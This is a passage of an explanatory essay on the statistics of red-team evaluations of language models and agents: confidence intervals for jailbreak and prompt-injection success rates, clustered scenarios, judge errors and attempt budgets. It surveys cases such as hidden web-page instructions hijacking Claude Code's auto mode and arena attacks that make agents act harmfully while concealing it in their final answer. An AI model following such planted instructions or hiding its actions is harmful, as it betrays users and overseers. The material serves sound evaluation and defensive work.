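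Even a prompt-by-prompt comparison cannot establish the ranking of Claude and o1-preview at the 5% significance level. Cisco appears to have used the same 50 prompts throughout, and the two models' totals differ by five. In the case most favorable to the ranking, every prompt that worked on o1-preview also worked on Claude, and five more worked on Claude alone. Five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is still above 5%. If instead ten prompts worked only on Claude and five only on o1-preview, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

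### When no attack succeeds

Zero successful attacks out of 50 is easy to misread as a failure rate of zero. Suppose an email agent withstands 50 different hijacking attempts. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. An agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 50 about 60% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence against a 1% failure rate.

To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set the chance of a clean result equal to 5%:

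(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 attempts, the limit is 6% (5.8% without the approximation). An agent with that failure rate would let through about 60 of every 1,000 such attacks.

The Wilson interval for zero out of 50 has a slightly higher upper limit, 7.1%, because a two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% chance of error into 2.5% at each end, while the rule of three puts it all at one end. The rule of three also applies to refusals. R1 refused none of 50 prompts, so it might still have refused up to about 6% of similar ones.

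To rule out a failure rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts without a successful attack, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the exact figure for 1% as 299, provided the trials are approximately independent. Small security tests often don't meet that condition.

### Fifty runs of five scenarios

Rerunning a scenario takes less work than writing a new one, so testers often reach a respectable number of tests by repeating scenarios. Suppose a consultant writes five scenarios in which a hidden instruction tells an agent to forward a confidential file, and runs each one ten times. The agent forwards the file every time in two scenarios and never in the other three.

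The report would give 20 successes in 50 runs, or 40%, with a Wilson interval of 28% to 54%. But the consultant learned almost nothing more about how the agent handles hidden instructions in general by running each scenario more than once. The evidence for that is two successes in five scenarios, which gives an interval of 12% to 77%. Five different scenarios could easily have produced one success or four.

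With *J* scenarios and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average (its squared standard error) is *B*/*J* + *W*/(*JK*). Here *B* measures how much the true rate differs between scenarios, and *W* measures how much the result varies between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario shrink only the second term. In the consultant's test *W* is zero, so even a thousand runs of each scenario would not reduce the uncertainty. Treating the 50 runs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

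Errors of that size happen in real evaluations. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, cites Miller for the finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found the usual standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The same problem arises when a tester rewords one request in ten ways. Statisticians call such related trials a cluster and usually treat the whole cluster as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by resampling whole questions, keeping all the rewordings of a question together.

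A standard formula widens the error bars on clustered data, but it works poorly with only a handful of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that its intervals were still unreliable on small datasets. They prefer a Bayesian model that explicitly includes the differences between clusters. Writing more scenarios would help the consultant more than any formula.

Repeated runs can still show how reliably a particular attack works. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on another try, which a single answer at temperature 0 cannot reveal. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests, unaltered, to the small open model Llama 2-7B a hundred times at a common temperature setting. This produced 5,000 answers, but they correctly reported the result as a share of 50 requests. Semgrep ran each model eight times on the FreeBSD bug, which likewise shows how consistently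 a model finds that bug but provides very little evidence about other bugs.

### These questions or questions like them

The uncertainty in a result also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to attack success rates.

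On Cisco's 50 prompts, o1-preview did better than Claude, with 13 successful attacks against it compared with 18 against Claude. The models ran at temperature 0, so a repeat under the same conditions would probably give much the same count. The ranking would stand if only those 50 prompts mattered. The Wilson intervals estimate how the models would do on other prompts like these.

Cisco's sample also falls between the two, because the 50 prompts were drawn at random from a fixed set of 400. Sampling from a finite set reduces the uncertainty, but here only by about 6%. R1 could have refused as many as 21 of the 400 prompts, and a random sample of 50 would still have included none of them slightly more than 5% of the time.

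Confidence intervals don't cover the error in generalizing from HarmBench to the requests real attackers make, because HarmBench is not a random sample of those requests. The test has also aged, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page now marks it as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, shows how error bars depend on whether an evaluator is estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √*n* gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark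 accuracy. An evaluator who does not specify which accuracy is being estimated can report intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds that model *i* succeeds on question *j* are *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *b*ⱼ is how easy the question is. The analysis treats the *b*ⱼ values as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates abilities and easiness together from all the models' answers. Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks.

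The method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to a plain average, with narrower intervals. It also identifies unusually hard questions, which may be faulty, and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On logic problems, the questions differed less, and the models were less consistent when a question was repeated. An evaluator would gain more from adding questions to a test like the first, and more from extra runs on a test like the second.

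The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, mainly about how difficulty varies between questions. An analyst can check these reasonably well with 22 models and hundreds of questions, but could check them only weakly with six models and 50 prompts. R1's perfect score would also be a problem because, in the simple version above, no finite value of *a*ᵢ fits it best. A small tester will usually do better with paired prompts and a Wilson interval.

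### Larger tests can be too small as well

Academic safety tests are usually bigger than Cisco's, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that the usual 100 to 500 harmful prompts are still too few for many comparisons. If attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues expect the real uncertainty to be larger, since models' answers vary from run to run and real attackers' prompts differ from those in a dataset. Researchers often cut datasets to reduce computing costs, in some studies to 40 or 50 prompts, and many do not document how they chose the prompts.

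The main example from Beyer and colleagues compares nearly the same two models that resisted attack best in Cisco's test. In 2024 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 gave the right response to 274 and Claude to 247, a gap that would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. On 250 harmless prompts, the scores were 232 and 222, a gap that would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The public data therefore supported only the claim about harmful requests, but Beyer and colleagues accept both claims because OpenAI also had larger internal tests.

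The difference between the two models' scores on the harmful prompts depended on the judge. When people checked the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant.

The example supports using larger samples, but it somewhat overstates how little the data could show. Beyer and colleagues used a test for separate samples, although both models had answered the same prompts. If all 18 of the harmless prompts that o1 got wrong were among the 28 that Claude got wrong, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.002, and the second half of the claim would hold too. The totals don't show whether the models' errors overlapped that much. A few hundred prompts may be plenty to detect a ten-point gap when the evaluator keeps the result for each prompt, but too few when only the totals are available.

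### When a few prompts are enough

Small samples can be enough to show large differences, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. They note that Andriushchenko and colleagues needed only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to a model can reach very high success rates.

Fifty prompts were more than enough for Cisco's comparison of R1 with o1-preview. If the true rates were 100% for R1 and 26% for o1-preview, a test with eight prompts per model would find a significant difference about 87% of the time. Critics who dismissed Cisco's finding about R1 because of the sample size would have been wrong about this central comparison, though right about the finer rankings.

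A small test can show a difference between models when the gap is large and the tester decided in advance which models to compare. A tester who runs 20 models on ten prompts each and then reports the most striking pair will often be reporting a difference due to chance. The gap also has to come from the models rather than the test setup. If the judge is too lenient toward one model's answers, or one model faces a larger attack budget, adding prompts will make the measurement more precise but won't correct the bias.

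The reply also doesn't help with rare failures, however serious they are. A bank may care a great deal whether an agent leaks a file once in 100 attacks or once in 1,000, but either agent will usually leak nothing in a test of 50.

Differences among the strongest models are now often too small for a 50-prompt test to detect. In a May 2026 Cisco evaluation that used 30,090 single-message prompts, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4, 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, and 34.2% against Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). About 25 prompts per model would usually be enough to distinguish Grok from GPT-5.4. Distinguishing GPT-5.4 from Opus 4.6 would take about 5,900 prompts per model, using a separate sample for each. In a 50-prompt test, GPT-5.4 would resist every attack about a quarter of the time.

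## What one working attack proves and what a clean score leaves open

A single successful jailbreak proves that GPT-5.4 can be jailbroken, even if the test was small, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it can't be. Readers often mistake a clean score for proof that a model is secure, and a working attack for proof that it is worse than its rivals.

### Why failed attacks prove less than successful ones

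One confirmed success proves that an attack exists, but the claim that no attack exists applies to every input anyone could write. Twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ sequences, so a test covers almost none of the possibilities. *SoK* (2024), a paper on guarantees in software security, treats "secure" as a universal claim that favorable evidence can never confirm.

Sampling usually works in other fields. A random sample of car journeys, for example, gives a good estimate of how often brakes fail, because next month's journeys will be much like this month's. But attackers search for weak points, dropping what fails and reusing what works, so the attacks used on a model after release may come mostly from the few kinds that the test missed.

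Herley (2016) concluded in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can refute a claim that a safeguard is necessary, because observation can show that a system is insecure but not that an arbitrary system is secure. Suppose a company holds that any model that fails a jailbreak test is insecure. To refute this, a critic would need a model that failed the test but was secure, and no observation could establish that it was secure. The company can therefore learn from an attack that its rules are too lax, but it has no equally direct way to learn that they are too strict. It can avoid this problem by estimating rates and losses, as in the earlier email agent example, because evidence can raise or lower those estimates.

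### The clean score for Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Until then, the agent had by default asked the user to approve its actions. In auto mode, an automated classifier blocks actions that look dangerous, and another filter looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with several tests, including a prompt-injection evaluation commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

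Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data. The attacks had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, so all the reported models faced them for the first time. Every model used the same browser integration built by Trajectory Labs. This made the comparison fairer but left out any protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

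The table shows results for three Claude models and for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sol's counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model | 0% |
| Latest Claude models, no added safeguards | not given | 0.09% on average |
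| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review mode | 42 of 720 | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access mode | 137 of 720 | 19.03% |

If all 720 runs were independent, the rule of three would put the highest plausible success rate against each Claude model at about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, and if only the 72 scenarios count, the limit is about 4%. The data can't show which figure is closer, because no attack succeeded and so there is no way to estimate how much success rates vary between scenarios. For a company worried about attacks that Trajectory Labs did not write, 4% is the safer figure.

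Counting successes by attempt and by scenario can give very different results, as another Anthropic test shows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The scenario count matters more when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

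The Trajectory Labs result is good evidence for a ranking on these particular attacks. The 42 successful attacks on Sol in Auto-review mode must have come from at least five scenarios, since each scenario had only ten runs. A split of five scenarios to none would just miss significance in a paired test (p = 6.25%), and six to none would reach it. Sol probably failed in more than five scenarios, because with only five it would have had to fail in 42 of their 50 runs.

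The zero is much weaker evidence that auto mode was responsible. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs. Even if auto mode made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that both successes occurred in the runs without it. The attacks succeeded too rarely against these models to show how much protection auto mode added.

Anthropic had better evidence on that point from its own browser test, which used 129 scenarios with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, attackers succeeded at least once in 81 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Opus 5. With auto mode on, those numbers fell to one and zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* noted that the zero held only with auto mode on. But "solved" means that every attack fails, and a clean result in 129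 scenarios is compatible with attackers succeeding in up to 2.3% of even similar scenarios. The system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

The announcement also contained evidence that auto mode can fail. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, a large improvement on human review, but let 116 through. Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves.

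### Why a working attack did not contradict the zero

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, responded to the announcement a day later in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He readily accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. He wanted to believe the zero too, but asked for "more independent confirmation" and described a possible attack that no version of auto mode seemed likely to stop. In an earlier public conversation, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told him that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", which is the kind of universal claim that no test can support.

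Later that month, independent researcher Johann Rehberger's targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, in samples of five. Rehberger tested three variants and called the results representative of a motivated attack "but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (2026).

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the attack's success rate. The Wilson interval is 23% to 88% for three successes in five and 38% to 96% for four. One success in fifteen runs would have shown just as firmly that the attack can work.

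An attack success rate is an average over the attacks the tester chose. If attack *a* works with probability *s*ₐ and makes up a share *w*ₐ of the test, the expected rate is the sum of *w*ₐ*s*ₐ over all the attacks. An attack that works 70% of the time adds nothing to this sum if the tester never tries it, but an attacker who knows about it will use it every time and succeed at that 70% rate. Even if one in every 1,000 possible scenarios contained such an attack, a random set of 72 scenarios would include none 93% of the time.

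The attack also seems to have differed in kind from those in the evaluation. Willison added a note to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) on August 30, accepting a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. Even a perfect defense against prompt injection might therefore not have stopped it. The software may also have changed since Trajectory Labs tested the versions available in mid-July, but the two results are compatible even if it did not.

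Anthropic told Rehberger the behavior was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company called auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, "not a security guarantee". That fairly describes what the tests could support, though a customer who had seen only the row of zeros might well have expected more. In October Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on the same plans.

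Rehberger and Willison both recommend running coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or other credentials within reach. An agent that can't reach a password can't leak it, whatever it reads, so the argument for a sandbox doesn't depend on a measured success rate. The sandbox could have flaws, but checking it is a narrower task for a company than checking every text a model might read.

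### How far a result should change an estimate

A clean score can still be useful evidence about a rate, and the likelihood ratio measures how useful it is. This ratio is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. In the email-agent example, a failed test tripled the odds that a model was unsafe, so its likelihood ratio was 3.

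Suppose a model resists all 50 independent attacks in a test, and a company wants to know whether the true attack success rate is 1% or 5%. The probability of a clean result is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, if the rate is 1%, and 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, if it is 5%. The result favors the lower rate by about 8 to 1. If the company had thought the two rates equally likely, it should now be 89% confident in the lower one.

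The same result is nearly useless for deciding between a rate of 1% and one of 0.1%. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass all 50 trials 95.1% of the time, so the result favors 0.1% by only 1.6 to 1. For Claude Code in auto mode, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how a reader treats the repeated runs. The zero result favors 0.1% over 1% by about 680 to 1 if the runs count as 720 independent trials, but by only about 2 to 1 if they count as 72.

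A likelihood ratio also measures how much a clean score weakens the case that a working attack exists. Let *d* be the probability that the tester would find an attack if one existed. A clean score has probability 1 − *d* if an attack exists and 1 if none does, so it favors "no attack exists" by a ratio of 1/(1 − *d*). The table shows the effect on a reader who was 99% sure beforehand that an attack existed, a reasonable starting point given how earlier models have fared.

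| Chance that the tester would find an existing attack (*d*) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Reader's confidence afterward that an attack exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 98.9% |
| 50% | 2 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 90.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 49.7% |

The number of prompts is a poor guide to *d*. Thousands of attempts with a few well-known tricks may be less likely to uncover a weakness than a week's work by an expert who can adapt to each refusal. A report of a clean score is more informative if it includes who searched, for how long, and whether they could adapt their attacks to the model's answers.

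The main uncertainty about a reported success is whether it was real. If a test finds a real attack half the time and reports a false success 2% of the time, a reported success is 25 times as likely when an attack exists as when none does. Reading the transcript takes very little effort and can raise that ratio a great deal. A larger sample might lower it, because an unreliable judge has more chances to make a mistake.

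### When every model has a working attack

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to the saying that attackers need only one vulnerability while defenders must be perfect. By that standard, a system is either secure or insecure. Every system of significant size has flaws, so all of them count as insecure, and the label doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

The 2026 Indirect Prompt Injection Arena showed that this applies to AI agents. Gray Swan, a security company, ran the three-week competition with AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. Participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by hiding instructions in material that an agent would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian,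 Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

Participants broke every model, but some were much harder to break than others. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. One working attack on Gemini would have proved to a buyer that it was vulnerable, but not that it was easier to break than Opus, since some attacks worked on Opus too.

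How much a success contributes to a ranking depends on how many attempts came before it. The table treats attempts as independent and compares a model that has Opus's rate to one that has Gemini's.

| Attempts made | Chance of at least one success at a rate of 0.5% | Chance at a rate of 8.5% | Likelihood ratio for the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% | 12 |
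| 100 | 39.4% | almost 100% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

An attack that works on the first try is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model is one of the weaker ones, but an attack found after a thousand tries is almost no evidence of that. A blog post that demonstrates an attack without mentioning the failed attempts still proves that the attack works, but a reader can't use it to rank the model. A clean score on a small test would also have misled buyers. In a random sample of fifty attempts from the competition, Opus 4.5 would have had a perfect score 78% of the time, although participants broke it about 60 times in all.

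The Arena's rates also have weaknesses as a ranking. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use. The broad order of the models is more credible. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the order stayed largely stable throughout the competition. Participants also broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition but Opus in only 13.

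*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) emphasizes that successful attacks kept coming at a roughly constant rate. This is a good reason not to assume that a model is secure once it has withstood some fixed number of attempts. But it does not show that models have an endless supply of different weaknesses, because the organizers removed only exact duplicates and counted a slightly reworded attack as a new success. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

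The organizers also selected 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A company that abandons the strongest model because someone has published an attack on it will therefore quite likely move to a model that the same attack also breaks.

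Newer models are harder to attack, but attacks still succeed against them. Gray Swan and its partners have since built a benchmark from a later round, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. In Anthropic's tests on it, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because attacks worked on both models, only the success rates distinguish them, and rates are comparable only within the same test. OpenAI's own tests put Sol's rate at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, while Trajectory Labs measured 5.83% with Auto-review and 19.03% without it. Comparing Opus 5's 0.2% with that last figure would make Sol seem about 95 times as easy to attack, but the ratio on the shared benchmark was about 15.

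## How prompts, attempts and scoring change the result

The published rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which range from 3.1% to 19.03%, could all be correct because the testers were measuring different things. A model has a different attack success rate for each combination of requests, attack conditions and definition of success. A larger sample only brings a tester closer to the rate for the combination they chose.

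### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, and argue that testers should define this probability before measuring it. The definition has three parts. The goals are the harmful requests an attacker might make, including how common each kind is. The conditions are what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. The success criterion determines which answers count as harmful. The tester also needs a rule for combining repeated attempts, such as counting a request as a success if any attempt on it works.

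Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would accept the result as evidence that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. The comparison would lack what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, because the two quantities are not worth comparing.

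Their other requirement is measurement validity, meaning that the study measures the quantities it sets out to compare. A trial that missed more deaths in one group than in the other would lack it. So would a jailbreak test whose "harmful" prompts include requests for dating tips, or whose judge mistakes a warning for a refusal.

### Wording and language

Most testers give a model each request in a single wording. To measure how much wording matters, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, 2026) gave five older models 370 harmful requests from public collections, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, English mixed with Chinese phrases, and an indirect question. An AI judge then decided whether each answer gave usable harmful help. The table shows how often it found such help for four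 of the models and three of the forms.

| Form of the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 5.4% | 7.6% | 14.9% | 18.9% |
| Chinese translation | 6.2% | 13.5% | 7.8% | 20.0% |
| Indirect question | 6.2% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help about twice as often as GPT-4o-mini (on 55 requests versus 28). In Chinese the order reversed, with 29 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-4o-mini. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap, but this pair stands out among the ten pairs of models, so it probably overstates the usual effect. DeepSeek-V3 went from worst of the five models to second best when the requests were rephrased as indirect questions. Part of that improvement reflects a change in what was asked, because the judge found that only 82% of the indirect questions kept the original intent. GPT-4o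 had the lowest rate of harmful help in all five forms of the requests.

No single form of the prompts was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues made 20 comparisons, each between a rewording and the original on one model. Only six differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing, and in five of them the model gave harmful help less often when the prompts were reworded. Translating the prompts may therefore make a test easier for a model to pass, even if the tester meant to make it harder.

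The rewordings had a larger effect on which requests succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help on 14.9% of the requests in their original form, but on 27.8% in at least one of the five forms. On average, a single form drew harmful help on about half of the requests that the five forms did together. Random variation in the answers does not seem to explain this. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, the judge's verdict on each request stayed the same. Rewording also affected harmless prompts. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of a separate set were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other form.

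A tester limited to 50 prompts could try five wordings each of only ten requests, and using so few requests would greatly increase the sampling error. A better plan is to keep 50 different requests, assign each a wording at random, and give every model the same versions. The result is then an average over several wordings.

An attack's settings can matter more than the wording of the request. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran one well-known jailbreaking program on 100 requests from HarmBench. They tested three standard sets of instructions for the model that writes the attacks, each with one, two and three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the nine combinations had success rates from 17% to 69%, with an average of 39.7%. At least one combination succeeded on 88% of the requests.

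A tester could honestly publish 17%, 69% or 88% from running this program on this model. Maple and colleagues recommend reporting the best rate, the average and the combined coverage over all settings tried. The average shows what to expect from an attacker who picks a setting without much thought, while coverage shows what a persistent attacker could achieve. To compare two models, a buyer needs the same measure for both.

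### Single messages and conversations

An attacker can reply to a refusal, which a single-message test cannot capture. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using 2,006 single messages per model as well as conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Attack success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for the single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for the conversations. The models also ranked differently in the two tests.

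| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The conversation test's 6,986 attacks came from only 1,456 conversations, or about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model. Conley and Chang calculate their error margins from the number of attacks, which gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. If attacks within a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as 9 points. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and Nova 2 Lite is statistically significant even with the wider margin, but Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is not significant with either.

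It is less clear how much of the change came from the conversations themselves. An attacker who is allowed several turns can always stop after the first, so additional turns alone cannot make a model safer. Yet success rates against Amazon's three Nova models were 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must also have differed in their requests or methods of attack. Cisco's team also chose some prompts for their high success rates, so neither column estimates how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

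Turning reasoning mode on or off made almost as much difference as the choice of model. Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate of 43.47% in the conversation test with reasoning on, less than half its rate with reasoning off. A buyer who knows only that a test covered "Grok 4.1 Fast" can't tell which rate applies.

Buyers should give more weight to the test that resembles their own use. Strangers can argue with a public chatbot for as long as they like, so the conversation results are more relevant to a company that runs one. Those results matter less for a tool that reads one document at a time and never answers its author.

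### How many attempts the attacker gets

The earlier calculation for 25 attempts has a general form. If each of *K* independent attempts on a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p* = 0.01), so 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time.

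The formula applies to a single request, and using it on an average over many requests can be badly misleading. In CAISI's agent hijacking test, making 25 attempts raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The smaller rise implies that some tasks were much harder than others, or that an attack that failed once on a task tended to keep failing.

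The number of attempts per request can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a tester has 50 requests, and each attempt at any of them has a 10% chance of succeeding against model A. Against model B, six of the requests always succeed and the other 44 never do. With one attempt per request, the tester would expect about five successes against A and six against B, so A would look slightly safer. With 25 attempts per request, the tester would expect about 46 successes against A and still only six against B. Both results would be correct, so a buyer would need to know how many attempts a real attacker could make. An attacker can make far fewer attempts against a service that suspends accounts after a few refused requests than against an email agent that reads whatever strangers send it.

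Success rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable, just as two-year and three-year survival rates aren't. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for a rival method. Huang and colleagues judged one answer per request for the rival method, but for their own attack they generated 392 answers per request and judged the most promising one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, 392 answers will include at least one success 98% of the time.

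Chouldechova and colleagues then tested what an attacker could achieve by repetition alone. They gave Llama 2 7B the 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, unaltered, 50 times each and at an unusually random setting. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer was judged a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and many of the 160 prompts were harmless, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is. But it is a good reason to check what plain requests would achieve with the same number of tries before crediting an attack with a high score.

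Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, another small open model, by changing the attack budget. They first allowed an attack called DeepInception one answer per request and a rewriting attack up to 25. DeepInception's success rate was 32% and the rewriting attack's was 64%. When they allowed both up to five answers, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point in the second test instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change.

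### Who or what counts the successes

The same study contains an extreme example of how much the judge matters. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 requests, giving 150 results per attack. The simplest judge looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. By that standard, a family of attacks based on translation into less common languages succeeded 144 times (96.0%), the highest rate of the eight. A stricter judge, a Qwen3 model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was, counted only four successes for the same family (2.7%), the lowest rate of the eight.

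The answers explain much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer is clearly not a successful attack, because it gives no help even though it does not refuse. The strict judge's figure is uncertain too, because nobody had checked the judge's accuracy in this setting and the same Qwen3 model had helped to construct some of the other attacks.

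A judge's mistakes distort the result more as attempts increase, because a tester who counts any success gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, independently each time, it will count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt failed. Something similar happened with the 100 answers that Nguyen and colleagues collected for each unaltered request. The keyword judge marked at least one answer as a success for every request, the strict judge did so for half of them, and one of the researchers, reading informally, did so for about 42%.

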